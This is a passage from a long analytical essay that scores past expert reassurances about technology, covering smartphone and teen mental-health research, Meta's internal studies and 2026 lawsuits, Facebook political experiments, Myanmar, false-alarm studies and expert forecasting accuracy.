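To find out how far researchers agree, Valerio Capraro, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues asked them whether each of 26 claims from *The Anxious Generation* was probably true or probably false. They invited 229 researchers, including some suggested by other invitees, and posted the survey on academic forums. Altogether, 288 people received it and 137 rated at least one claim. Haidt and Rausch describe the results in *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, published in their own newsletter, After Babel.

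For all 26 claims, more experts answered "probably true" than "probably false", and for 23 of them a majority answered "probably true". For example, two-thirds agreed that heavy daily use of smartphones and social media can cause social deprivation, while 17% thought this was probably false.

The organisers then drafted a statement about the evidence for each claim and revised it until nearly everyone could accept it, or until three rounds had passed. More than 97% accepted that there was evidence of declining adolescent mental health in several countries, and that heavy use of phones and social media can cause some sleep problems. Most of the other statements became very mild. The final statement on social deprivation said that even the direction of any effect probably depends on individual and social factors. A majority thought a minimum age of 16 would help adolescents, but the agreed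 statement called the evidence preliminary.

The 137 may not be representative of all researchers. Sceptics may have been less willing to take part in a study built around Haidt's book, and Ferguson answered the first survey but later withdrew. The organisers let nominators decide who counted as an expert. Haidt and Rausch helped refine the wording of the claims but did not help analyse the answers. Many of the claims are only that heavy use "can cause" a problem, and someone who thinks it seldom does could still easily agree.

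Respondents agreed less about the overall effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents, with 26% saying it was negative, 4% saying it was positive and 67% saying it depended on the circumstances. The survey can't show what most researchers worldwide believe, but it is very hard to reconcile with the claim that they had agreed there was little to worry about.

### What the companies found

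Meta had information that outside researchers did not. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, released thousands of internal documents. In one six-country study among them, about one in three teenage girls with body image problems said Instagram made those problems worse, while 22% said it made them better. Arturo Béjar, another former employee, later disclosed the survey that found frequent sexual advances towards users aged 13 to 15. In the same survey, 28% of that age group said they had seen bullying on Instagram in the past week.

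Answers like these show what users believe is making them unhappy, and they can be mistaken about that. Their answers are much better evidence about events, since a 14-year-old who doesn't know why she feels depressed still knows whether a stranger has sent her a sexual message.

Meta also ran an experiment in 2020, called Project Mercury, in which it worked with the research company Nielsen to have a random group of users deactivate Facebook for a week. According to documents from a lawsuit by American school districts, those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the work and dismissed the results as "tainted" by negative press coverage. Participants' expectations are a weakness of every such experiment, but if Meta believed they had distorted this one, it could have published the results and explained the problem. One employee reportedly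 compared withholding the results to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes.

The documents from other companies are mostly about direct harm. A member of Snap's safety team wrote in 2022 that the company received around 10,000 reports of sexual blackmail a month, and that this was probably a small fraction of the total. An internal TikTok group noted that compulsive use went along with anxiety and lost sleep, but this is only a correlation. Lawyers suing the companies selected most of these passages, and Meta has complained of "cherry-picked quotes".

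### What the courts decided in 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, in the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed.

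In the same month as the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. In August a judge there added $567 million, most of it for treatment. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), the judge found that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had contributed to higher rates of depression, anxiety, self-harm and eating disorders among young people. Meta said it would appeal this decision too.

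Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, ending a federal trial, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta also agreed to limit children's daily time on its apps and stop sending them notifications during school hours. A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' depression and eating disorders, produced no verdict. Meta settled with both teenagers by 30 October, and Snap did so three days later, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

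Despite the large sums, these outcomes are limited evidence about whether social media harms teenagers in general. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was probably a substantial cause of one woman's problems. Social media could have harmed her badly even if its average effect were zero. The New Mexico jury decided whether Meta had misled people about safety, which is a question about honesty as much as health. The New Mexico judge came closest to ruling on the scientific dispute, but had to rely on the evidence that two opposing sides chose to present. A settlement doesn't establish causation. The $17 billion is about 8% of Meta's revenue for 2025, and a company might pay that much to avoid the risk of losing more.

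Lawsuits have helped researchers in another way, by forcing companies to hand over documents. Without them, outsiders would probably still not know about Mercury.

### Scoring each version

The doubters made several different claims, and they did not all turn out equally well.

| Reassurance | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Technology use explains very little of the variation in teenagers' well-being (Orben and Przybylski). | The links are stronger for girls and social media, but the overall figure stands. | Held |
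| Research has not shown that social media does large average harm to teenagers (Odgers, the National Academies). | Most experiments and long-term studies have found small effects or none. | Held |
| Social media use does not lead to later depression (Odgers). | The Manchester study supports this, and the American study of younger children contradicts it. | Unresolved |
| Social media is not to blame for the rise in mental illness among teenagers (Odgers). | Roll-out studies suggest some harm to whole groups, but nobody knows how much of the rise it explains. | Unresolved |
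| Concerns about "general social media use" are not warranted (Johannes and colleagues). | This is defensible if it means average hours, but not if it includes what teenagers ordinarily meet online. | Unresolved |
| Instagram and Facebook are safe places for teenagers (Meta). | Meta's own surveys found frequent sexual advances and bullying. | Failed |

The National Academies' claim gets the verdict "held" because it was about what research had shown, and in 2023 research had not shown a large average harm. Zuckerberg therefore had fairly good reason to cite it to the Senate the following month. But the reviewers could use only public evidence, and Meta had not published the results of Mercury.

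## Were fears about social media and politics justified?

In June 2009 thousands of Iranians protested against a presidential election they believed was rigged. Most Western journalists could not report from Tehran, so they followed events on Twitter, and some concluded that Twitter was making a revolution possible. "This is it. The big one," said Clay Shirky, who taught new media at New York University. Evgeny Morozov quotes this and many similar statements in his 2011 book *The Net Delusion*.

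Politicians and activists had the same hope. In *U.S. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's Remarks on Internet Freedom* (2010), Clinton promised to give such tools to people who would use them "to advance democracy and human rights", but warned that others were exploiting them to undermine those rights. Wael Ghonim, a Google manager whose anonymous Facebook page had helped to start Egypt's uprising, was less guarded. The day before President Mubarak resigned, he said, "If you want to free a society give them Internet access" (Weintraub, 2011, *Google Executive calls Egypt Revolution 2.0*).

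Morozov had objected as early as autumn 2009, in the magazine *Dissent*. Iran had fewer than 20,000 Twitter users before the protests, in a population of more than 70 million. The police could read Twitter too, which made it a poor place to plan a march, and Facebook showed them how activists were connected, information that regimes had once used torture to get. But Morozov went too far in claiming that a Twitter revolution could happen only where the state knew nothing about the internet. Egypt's government knew enough to cut nearly the whole country off the internet in January 2011, but it still fell two weeks later.

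By then Shirky had become more careful. In *The Political Power of Social Media* (2011), he listed failed protests alongside successful ones and expected change to take "years and decades". He thought the safest summary of the research was that digital tools "probably do not hurt in the short run" and might help democracy later. The political scientist Marc Lynch, in *After Egypt*, thought the new media had strengthened some abilities of authoritarian states and weakened others.

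Egypt has had a military strongman as president since 2014. Ghonim later wrote of his remark, "I was wrong", according to Fanack, a website about the Middle East. Freedom House, which rates political rights around the world, found that more countries lost freedom than gained it in every year from 2006 to 2024. That refutes the grander hopes for social media, but it doesn't show that social media caused the decline, which began before most people used social media and has many causes.

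### Zuckerberg's dismissal

By 2016 people were more worried about what social media was doing to established democracies. Two days after Donald Trump won that year's election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a conference that it was "a pretty crazy idea" that false news on Facebook had influenced the election "in any way". His company was under attack, and he was not reporting a study of the election. He argued that false news was a very small part of what people saw, that voters decided from their own experience, and that there was no reason to expect false stories on one side only, according to a transcript published by Poynter (2016). That weekend he added that more than 99% of what people saw on Facebook was authentic and that hoaxes were "extremely unlikely" to have changed the outcome, according to Fortune (2016).

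The 99% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers all posts, and most of what people see on Facebook has nothing to do with public affairs. False news should be compared with news as a whole, which made up 6.7% of what the typical American user saw in 2020. If the share was similar in 2016, up to about one news item in seven was false. This upper limit assumes that the other 1% consisted entirely of false news.

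Zuckerberg was also wrong to expect false stories to favour both candidates equally. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow found 115 false stories that favoured Trump, shared about 30 million times on Facebook, and 41 that favoured Clinton, shared about 8 million times. But they estimated that the average adult had seen and remembered only one or a few such stories. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so even a small effect could have decided the election. Nobody ran an experiment at the time that could have detected an effect that small.

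In September 2017 Zuckerberg said that calling the idea crazy "was dismissive and I regret it", according to TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Rejects Trump’s Claim That Facebook Is ‘Against Him’*. He expressed regret for his tone but still argued that Facebook's broader impact mattered more. He also now remembered denying that misinformation "changed the outcome", which is much easier to defend than denying that it had any influence.

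### The experiments of 2020

Zuckerberg had also said in 2016 that "filter bubbles", in which people see only views they already hold, were not really a problem. He said that almost everyone had some friends on the other side, and that the biggest filter was that users ignored what those friends posted.

Meta later let outside academics test this. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the typical American user got 50.4% of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from opposing ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to false news, also cites an earlier experiment in which Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from news outlets they disagreed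 with, even when they had subscribed to those outlets.

Nyhan and colleagues then cut the share of content from like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% for some users, to see whether their attitudes would change. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the same collaboration showed users the newest posts first instead of using the usual ranking. Another of its experiments, summarised in the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), removed reshared posts. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reported the political results of the deactivation experiment described in the previous section.

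| Change | Participants | Length | Effect on polarisation | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | None detected | Less uncivil language in the feed; no change in belief in false claims |
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | None detected | Less time on the platforms, but more untrustworthy content in the feed |
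| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | None detected | Less knowledge of the news |
| Leaving the platform | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | 5 weeks longer than the comparison group | About 0.03 standard deviations lower, not significant | Less online political activity; no change in turnout |

These results are good evidence against the idea that Facebook's feed was rapidly making Americans hate each other, but they don't rule out effects that would matter over time. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation (how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's) has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, equal to nearly six years of growth at that rate.

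Leaving Facebook made people worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. It may also have made them less likely to believe false stories, such as the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots were cast, but the overall effect on belief in such stories was not statistically significant.

The effect on votes is the hardest to dismiss. The best estimate was that leaving Facebook cut Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by 1.16 percentage points, though the result narrowly missed the strict threshold described in the first section. The estimate is uncertain and may not apply to other voters, but an effect of that size could matter in a close election. Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one point each.

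A separate experiment on political advertising found "at most, a minimal impact", according to a brief from the Cato Institute. But the experiment could not rule out gains of up to 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, a rate at which an extra $10 million would bring in 300,000 votes.

### What the experiments could have missed

Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the deactivation study, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample. These participants were more liberal and more interested in politics than most users, though the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. Five weeks is also a short break for people who had used Facebook for years, and they could hardly avoid politics elsewhere at the time. In a smaller experiment before the 2018 midterms, leaving Facebook brought people's opinions on political issues closer together by 0.10 standard deviations.

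Meta's part in the work has drawn criticism too. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta's staff drew the samples and helped write and run the code. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the academics depended on Meta to tell them what data existed. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had taken emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in its ordinary feed. The comparison group in the feed experiments therefore saw less of this news than usual for part of the study.

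Recent experiments on other platforms have found more of an effect. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved users' views on several issues to the right, but turning it off for users who already had it did not move theirs to the left. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This may explain why switching off Facebook's algorithm for three months changed so little. On X, neither change significantly affected how users felt about the other party.

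Feelings did change when researchers targeted hostile posts directly. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported two ten-day experiments with 1,256 X users in total. In one, showing people fewer posts expressing partisan hatred warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points out of 100. In the other, showing people more of these posts had the opposite effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension, which didn't require a platform's permission, to test five alternative ways of ranking posts on more than 9,000 people. Over six months around the 2024 election, these reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. Promoting compassionate and nuanced posts over toxic ones reduced it by 0.042. Support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

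The 0.027 effect counts as significant while the 0.031 effect of leaving Facebook in 2020 does not, mainly because Allcott and colleagues used the stricter threshold. The two effects are about the same size, each equal to slightly more than a year of the long-term growth in polarisation.

Exposure to false news also depends on what people look for. In 2025 the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback searched six platforms in four European countries for topics such as health, climate and the war in Ukraine. Weighted by views, about 20% of the posts it found on TikTok contained misinformation, compared with 13% on Facebook and 2% on LinkedIn. Someone worried about vaccines can therefore see false posts often, even if such posts are a tiny part of the average feed.

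### Myanmar

By 2018 about 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used Facebook, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Many of them used no other part of the internet. From August 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

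Local organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that Facebook commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. Reuters later found that only two people were reviewing Burmese posts for the company in early 2015.

In April 2018 Zuckerberg told the news site Vox that Facebook's systems had detected messages inciting violence in Myanmar and stopped them. Six local organisations replied that they had found and reported the messages themselves, after the messages had circulated for days. Zuckerberg apologised. Facebook's own figures support the local groups. Warofka (2018), writing for the company in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, reported that in the last quarter of 2017 Facebook found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it. It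 raised this to 63% within a year.

In March 2018 the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar said that social media had played a "determining" role in the violence, according to TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence*. In August the mission more cautiously called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). The investigators held the army chiefly responsible and named its commander-in-chief and five other generals. They called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but said that how far posts had led to violence still needed examining.

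BSR consulted about 60 people in Myanmar and concluded that people had used Facebook to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". It also credited Facebook with greatly expanding free expression. Facebook paid for the work but did not control the text. However, the assignment did not include investigating human rights violations or judging how well Facebook enforced its rules, and a company can protect itself by choosing which questions are asked. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called BSR's report "anodyne". Warofka nevertheless conceded that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

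The best evidence that posts can lead to violence comes from Germany. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts surged, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use, and that this difference disappeared during internet outages. Nobody has made a similar comparison for Myanmar.

We can accept the results of the American experiments and still think that Facebook contributed to atrocities in Myanmar. If hateful posts made one in 10,000 of Myanmar's 20 million users willing to join an attack, that would be 2,000 people, enough to burn many villages. An experiment with 20,000 users would include about two such people. Even if their hostility rose by five standard deviations, the average would rise by only 0.0005 standard deviations, far too little for any of the American studies to detect. Those studies also took place in a country with working courts,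 many other sources of news and no army using Facebook to prepare the public for mass killing.

### Verdicts on the political reassurances

| Reassurance | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Digital tools probably do not hurt democracy in the short run (Shirky, summarising research). | Protesters, police and armies have all used them, and nobody has isolated the overall effect. | Unresolved |
| Five weeks on Facebook or Instagram has almost no effect on polarisation (Allcott and colleagues). | Later experiments with other feeds have also found small effects. | Held |
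| False news did not influence the 2016 election "in any way" (Zuckerberg). | This is almost certainly too strong, but nobody measured the effect. | Unresolved |
| Hoaxes are "extremely unlikely" to have changed the outcome in 2016 (Zuckerberg). | Most people remembered few false stories, but the margin was tiny. | Unresolved |
| Filter bubbles are not really a problem (Zuckerberg). | Most users saw some opposing content, but far more from their own side, and the algorithm added to the imbalance. | Held in part |
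| Facebook's systems caught incitement in Myanmar (Zuckerberg). | Local groups found the messages, and Facebook's systems missed most hate speech. | Failed |

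## Which reassurances failed, and what do the failures share?

Six of 34 reassurances about automation, the internet and social media clearly failed. Eight held, four held in part, and 16 are unresolved. All 34 came from named people, organisations or surveys of experts.

In the table, "total" claims are about a whole population, such as all workers or all teenagers, and "groups" claims are about only some of its members. "Timing" claims are about how soon a change would come or how long a problem would last. "Response" claims are about how governments or companies would deal with a problem.

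| Claim | Speaker | Horizon | Type | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook are safe for teenagers | Meta | Present | Groups | Failed | Its own surveys found frequent sexual advances |
| Facebook's systems caught incitement in Myanmar | Zuckerberg, 2018 | Past | Response | Failed | Local groups had found the messages |
| AI will change work gradually | MIT task force, 2020 | Decades | Timing | Failed for written work | Language models spread within a few years |
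| Security concerns will be solved | A third of experts surveyed, 2004 | 2014 | Timing | Failed | Online fraud kept growing |
| One failure is unlikely to affect much of the network | Gates, 1995 | None given | Total | Failed | The Amazon fault of 2025 |
| People will go out almost as much | Gates, 1995 | None given | Total | Failed | Time away from home fell by a fifth |
| Machinery does not lessen the demand for labour | Ricardo, 1819 | None given | Total | Held in part | Employment grew, but hand spinning collapsed |
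| Earnings will rise with productivity | National Academies, 1987 | None given | Total | Held in part | Men's typical pay fell, then recovered |
| Filter bubbles are not really a problem | Zuckerberg, 2016 | Present | Total | Held in part | Users saw some opposing views, but few |
| Policy will be to blame if unemployment rises | Commission, 1966 | 1975 | Response | Held in part | Oil prices shared the blame |
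| Technology eliminates jobs, not work | Commission, 1966 | 1975 | Total | Held | Employment grew with spending |
| Productivity growth will not much exceed 2.8% | Commission, 1966 | 1975 | Timing | Held | It was about 2% |
| Demand for less-skilled workers will not fall | Bureau, 1966 | 1975 | Groups | Held | Their numbers rose |
| Technology will not much raise unemployment | National Academies, 1987 | None given | Total | Held | Unemployment was 4.0% in 2000 |
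| Technology will cause no net loss of jobs | 52% of experts surveyed, 2014 | 2025 | Total | Held | Employment rose by 17 million |
| Technology use explains little of teenagers' well-being | Orben and Przybylski, 2019 | Present | Total | Held | The overall figure stands |
| Research has not shown large average harm to teenagers | Odgers; National Academies | Present | Total | Held | Most studies found small effects or none |
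| Facebook barely affects polarisation in five weeks | Allcott and colleagues, 2024 | Five weeks | Total | Held | Later experiments also found small effects |
| 88.7 million people will have jobs | Bureau, 1966 | 1975 | Total | Unresolved | Unemployment was far above the assumed 3% |
| No unknown technology will matter much | Bell, 1965 | 1985 | Timing | Unresolved | The microcomputer may or may not count |
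| A tax cut will bring unemployment to 4% | Council, 1963 | None given | Response | Unresolved | It did, but with help from the war |
| Better machinery cannot reduce demand for labour | McCulloch, 1821 | None given | Total | Unresolved | He did not say which workers he meant |
| Technology has not widened household inequality | National Academies, 1987 | Past | Groups | Unresolved | Later studies cover other years |
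| Rich countries will have more vacancies than workers | MIT task force, 2020 | 2040 | Total | Unresolved | It is too early to say |
| Tracking badges are worthwhile if those in control respect privacy | Want, 1995 | None given | Response | Unresolved | They did not reliably respect it |
| The internet will improve our own social lives | 85% of experts surveyed, 2010 | 2020 | Groups | Unresolved | Nobody asked them again |
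| The odds of finding pornography by accident are slim | Howard Schmidt, 1996 | Present | Total | Unresolved | They were slim per visit but not per year |
| Children's risks online resemble those offline | Palfrey's task force, 2008 | Present | Total | Unresolved | It held until 2010, but reports have risen |
| Social media does not lead to later depression | Odgers | Present | Total | Unresolved | Long-term studies conflict |
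| Social media did not cause the rise in teenage mental illness | Odgers, 2024 | Past | Total | Unresolved | Nobody knows how much it explains |
| Concerns about general social media use are unwarranted | Johannes and colleagues, 2024 | Present | Total | Unresolved | It depends what "use" includes |
| Digital tools probably do not hurt democracy | Shirky, 2011 | Short run | Total | Unresolved | Nobody has isolated the effect |
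| False news did not affect the election "in any way" | Zuckerberg, 2016 | Past | Total | Unresolved | Nobody measured it |
| Hoaxes very probably did not change the outcome | Zuckerberg, 2016 | Past | Total | Unresolved | The margin was tiny |

### Mostly about totals

Almost two-thirds of the claims were about totals, and only four were about specific groups. But the people who wanted reassurance were often weavers, typesetters or the parents of a particular child, and a claim about totals could be true without holding for them.

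| Type | Claims | Held | Held in part | Failed | Unresolved | Failures, from generous to harsh scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 22 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 0 to 6 |
| Groups | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Timing | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Response | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |

Claims about totals failed least often, but the other types have so few claims that changing one verdict would move a type's failure rate by 25 percentage points.

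A generous scorer could remove three of the six failures. Gates's forecast about time at home would be unresolved if we required evidence that the internet caused the change. His forecast about network failures could also be rated unresolved, because he gave no date and was right for many years. The MIT task force could be rated "held in part", since it was wrong mainly about written work. The same scorer could also count the Council's tax cut and Palfrey's findings as having held.

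A harsh scorer could count five of the unresolved claims as failures. Zuckerberg's "in any way" was almost certainly too strong, and Schmidt's odds were poor over a whole year. McCulloch's claim and the one by Johannes and colleagues were so broad that one serious exception could refute either. The condition in Want's claim was exactly what people were worried about. The same scorer would also call the 2014 jobs forecast unresolved, because nobody knows how many jobs there would have been without the technology.

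The number of failures therefore ranges from 3 to 11, or from a sixth to a half of the claims that get a definite verdict.

### Where the reassurances went wrong

Some reassurances were about a total that hid one group's losses, as Ricardo's hid those of the hand spinners. Others depended on conditions that were not met, such as the 3% unemployment that the Bureau assumed for 1975. According to the magazine The American Interest, Bell thought any modern economy at peace could have full employment if its government was "willing to use the fiscal powers available to it". A worker who relied on this was relying on Congress and on peace. Even a reassurance that holds for ten years can do damage if people stop paying attention. The magazine argues that Americans made a worse mistake later, because they had stopped debating automation by the time it began to hurt factory workers, after the recession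 of 1973–74.

Killingsworth's opponents relied partly on a study that tested a claim he had not made. They also had better evidence, but that study should not have reassured anyone.

When data are missing, a claim tends to remain unresolved rather than fail, as with Zuckerberg's claims about the 2016 election. The automation debate also lacked data. John Diebold, the consultant who gave the word "automation" its modern meaning, often complained that critics argued from anecdotes and that there were no reliable facts about how far automation had spread. He was right, but the optimists didn't have those facts either.

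The speaker's interests seem to matter most. Technology companies or people who worked at them made eight of the 34 claims. Of those eight, four failed, one held in part and none held outright. Only two of the other 26 failed. However, five of the eight came from Meta, so this is largely the record of one company, which attracted attention because things had gone wrong. Self-interest also doesn't explain all four failures. It is a likely reason for Zuckerberg's claim about Myanmar, but it had little to do with Gates's mistake about network failures.

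Gates and the MIT task force went wrong for another reason. They described the technology of their time fairly well, but the technology then changed. This may be the hardest kind of mistake to avoid, because studying the existing technology more carefully would not have revealed it.

### Why a third is not the failure rate

Six of the 18 claims with a definite verdict failed. The claims in the table are not a random sample of everything experts have said, so a third is not a reliable base rate, meaning the share of comparable past reassurances that failed.

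Suppose experts gave 1,000 reassurances and 50 failed. If historians wrote about 30 of the failures and 30 of the successes, half of the reassurances people remember would be failures, although the true rate was 5%. Successes are easily forgotten, and hardly anyone now remembers, for example, the scientists who doubted that coffee caused pancreatic cancer. Failures that drew little attention are forgotten too, as the loss of hand spinning was for a long time.

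The claims are also not independent. Six came from the 1966 Commission, its member Bell or the Bureau's projections for it. Counting each speaker once would give a different result.

A forecast can also be right by luck. Stekler and Thomas found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1989 projection of the American labour force in 2000 was only 0.2 million too high, out of 141 million, because two errors nearly cancelled out. The Census Bureau had expected too few people, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected too large a share of them to work. With the correct population, the projection would have been 3.8 million too high.

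### How often are alarms false?

The EU's European Environment Agency has studied ignored warnings in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, published in 2001, covered 14 cases, including asbestos and the collapse of fisheries. The agency asked its authors to judge decisions by what people knew at the time, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. In every case, there were early warnings but no preventive action. The editors invited industry to suggest cases of needless precaution, but found none they considered suitable.

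That left a gap, which the second volume tried to fill in 2013. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They found 88, most from a few books and articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and there was later at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the feared risk did not exist. To decide, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then national ones, then journal articles.

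| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Many of the supposed false alarms turned out to be real risks, which is striking because people who thought regulation excessive had picked most of them. But the count of four false alarms is much too low for judging reassurances, because it leaves out alarms that regulators never acted on. Health agencies correctly told parents that the MMR vaccine did not cause autism, for example, but that false alarm isn't counted because no agency restricted the vaccine. Adding all 11 cases in which regulators never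 acted gives 15 false alarms against 28 real risks. Fifteen is too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured women. If the 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be harmless, there would be 47 false alarms.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the review called highly uncertain risks "real". For example, it sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proof of cause. The criticism is serious, because the review's 28 real risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe.

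The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, also attacked the definition in an article carried by Cambridge Network. The group complained that the review called the evidence on genetically modified crops and the MMR vaccine unsettled. It was wrong about the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner had explained that large studies found no link with autism, and had listed the vaccine among the unregulated alarms.

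Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. Their evidence can't establish that, because neither the disputed regulations they examined nor the known disasters examined in the first volume show how many warnings there were altogether.

False alarms also do harm. In 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and some died as a result of the programme, but the epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but according to the minutes, his committee never really discussed the idea.

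Edward Lawless's 1977 book about public controversies over technology offers a better sample. He listed the warnings before science had settled many of them, so hindsight had less influence on his choice. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University later checked 31 of the book's health warnings, from 1948 to 1971, against newer evidence. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not, so an expert who had dismissed all 31 would have been wrong more often than right.

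Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often true than warnings from officials or campaigners. How much journalists or campaigners hyped a warning made no difference to whether it was true. But all these warnings were about health and had become public controversies, and the proportion of true warnings could easily be different for jobs or elections.

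### How good are experts at forecasting?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the best-known research on expert forecasts. He asked experts to predict political events and tracked the results for almost 20 years. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he said that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. If the same were true of reassurances, harms that experts gave a 10% chance would happen about 30% of the time.

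Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that non-experts did even worse than experts in this research, so it doesn't support the common conclusion that experts are useless. Collins also notes that simple algorithms did better than both groups. Similarly, extending past trends often worked as well as the Bureau's detailed projections.

Tetlock also found that the media prefer confident experts with one big idea, who tend to forecast worse than cautious ones, so the public hears an unusually poor selection of both alarms and reassurances. He added that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. Bank teller jobs fit this pattern, surviving for decades after cash machines arrived and then disappearing quickly.

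Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than the others, which gives little support to the idea that it is easier to predict that nothing terrible will happen than to predict change. Expertise helped little, if at all. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and most reassurances are about effects.

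*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, shows the same difference. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge the book's list of 100 likely innovations. They judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Yet in their main scenario, Kahn and Wiener expected lower-middle-class Americans to work only two-thirds as many hours in 2000 as in 1965, and working hours fell far less.

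*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents. A ten-year forecast counted as successful if the event came within three years of the predicted date, and longer forecasts had a proportionally wider margin. About 35% succeeded, including 47 of 128 about technology but only 17 of 91 about the economy. Only 10 of the 61 forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded, but 60 of those 61 came from a single 1964 study. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than ten-year ones. An earlier study by the same company had found that long-range forecasts did much worse, so these rates clearly depend on which forecasts are checked.

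Recent forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated its progress. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting contests) took part in a tournament on long-term risks. The two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups underestimated AI. On three tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, AI reached scores that the specialists had given a 21% to 44% chance and the superforecasters a 7% to 20% chance, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

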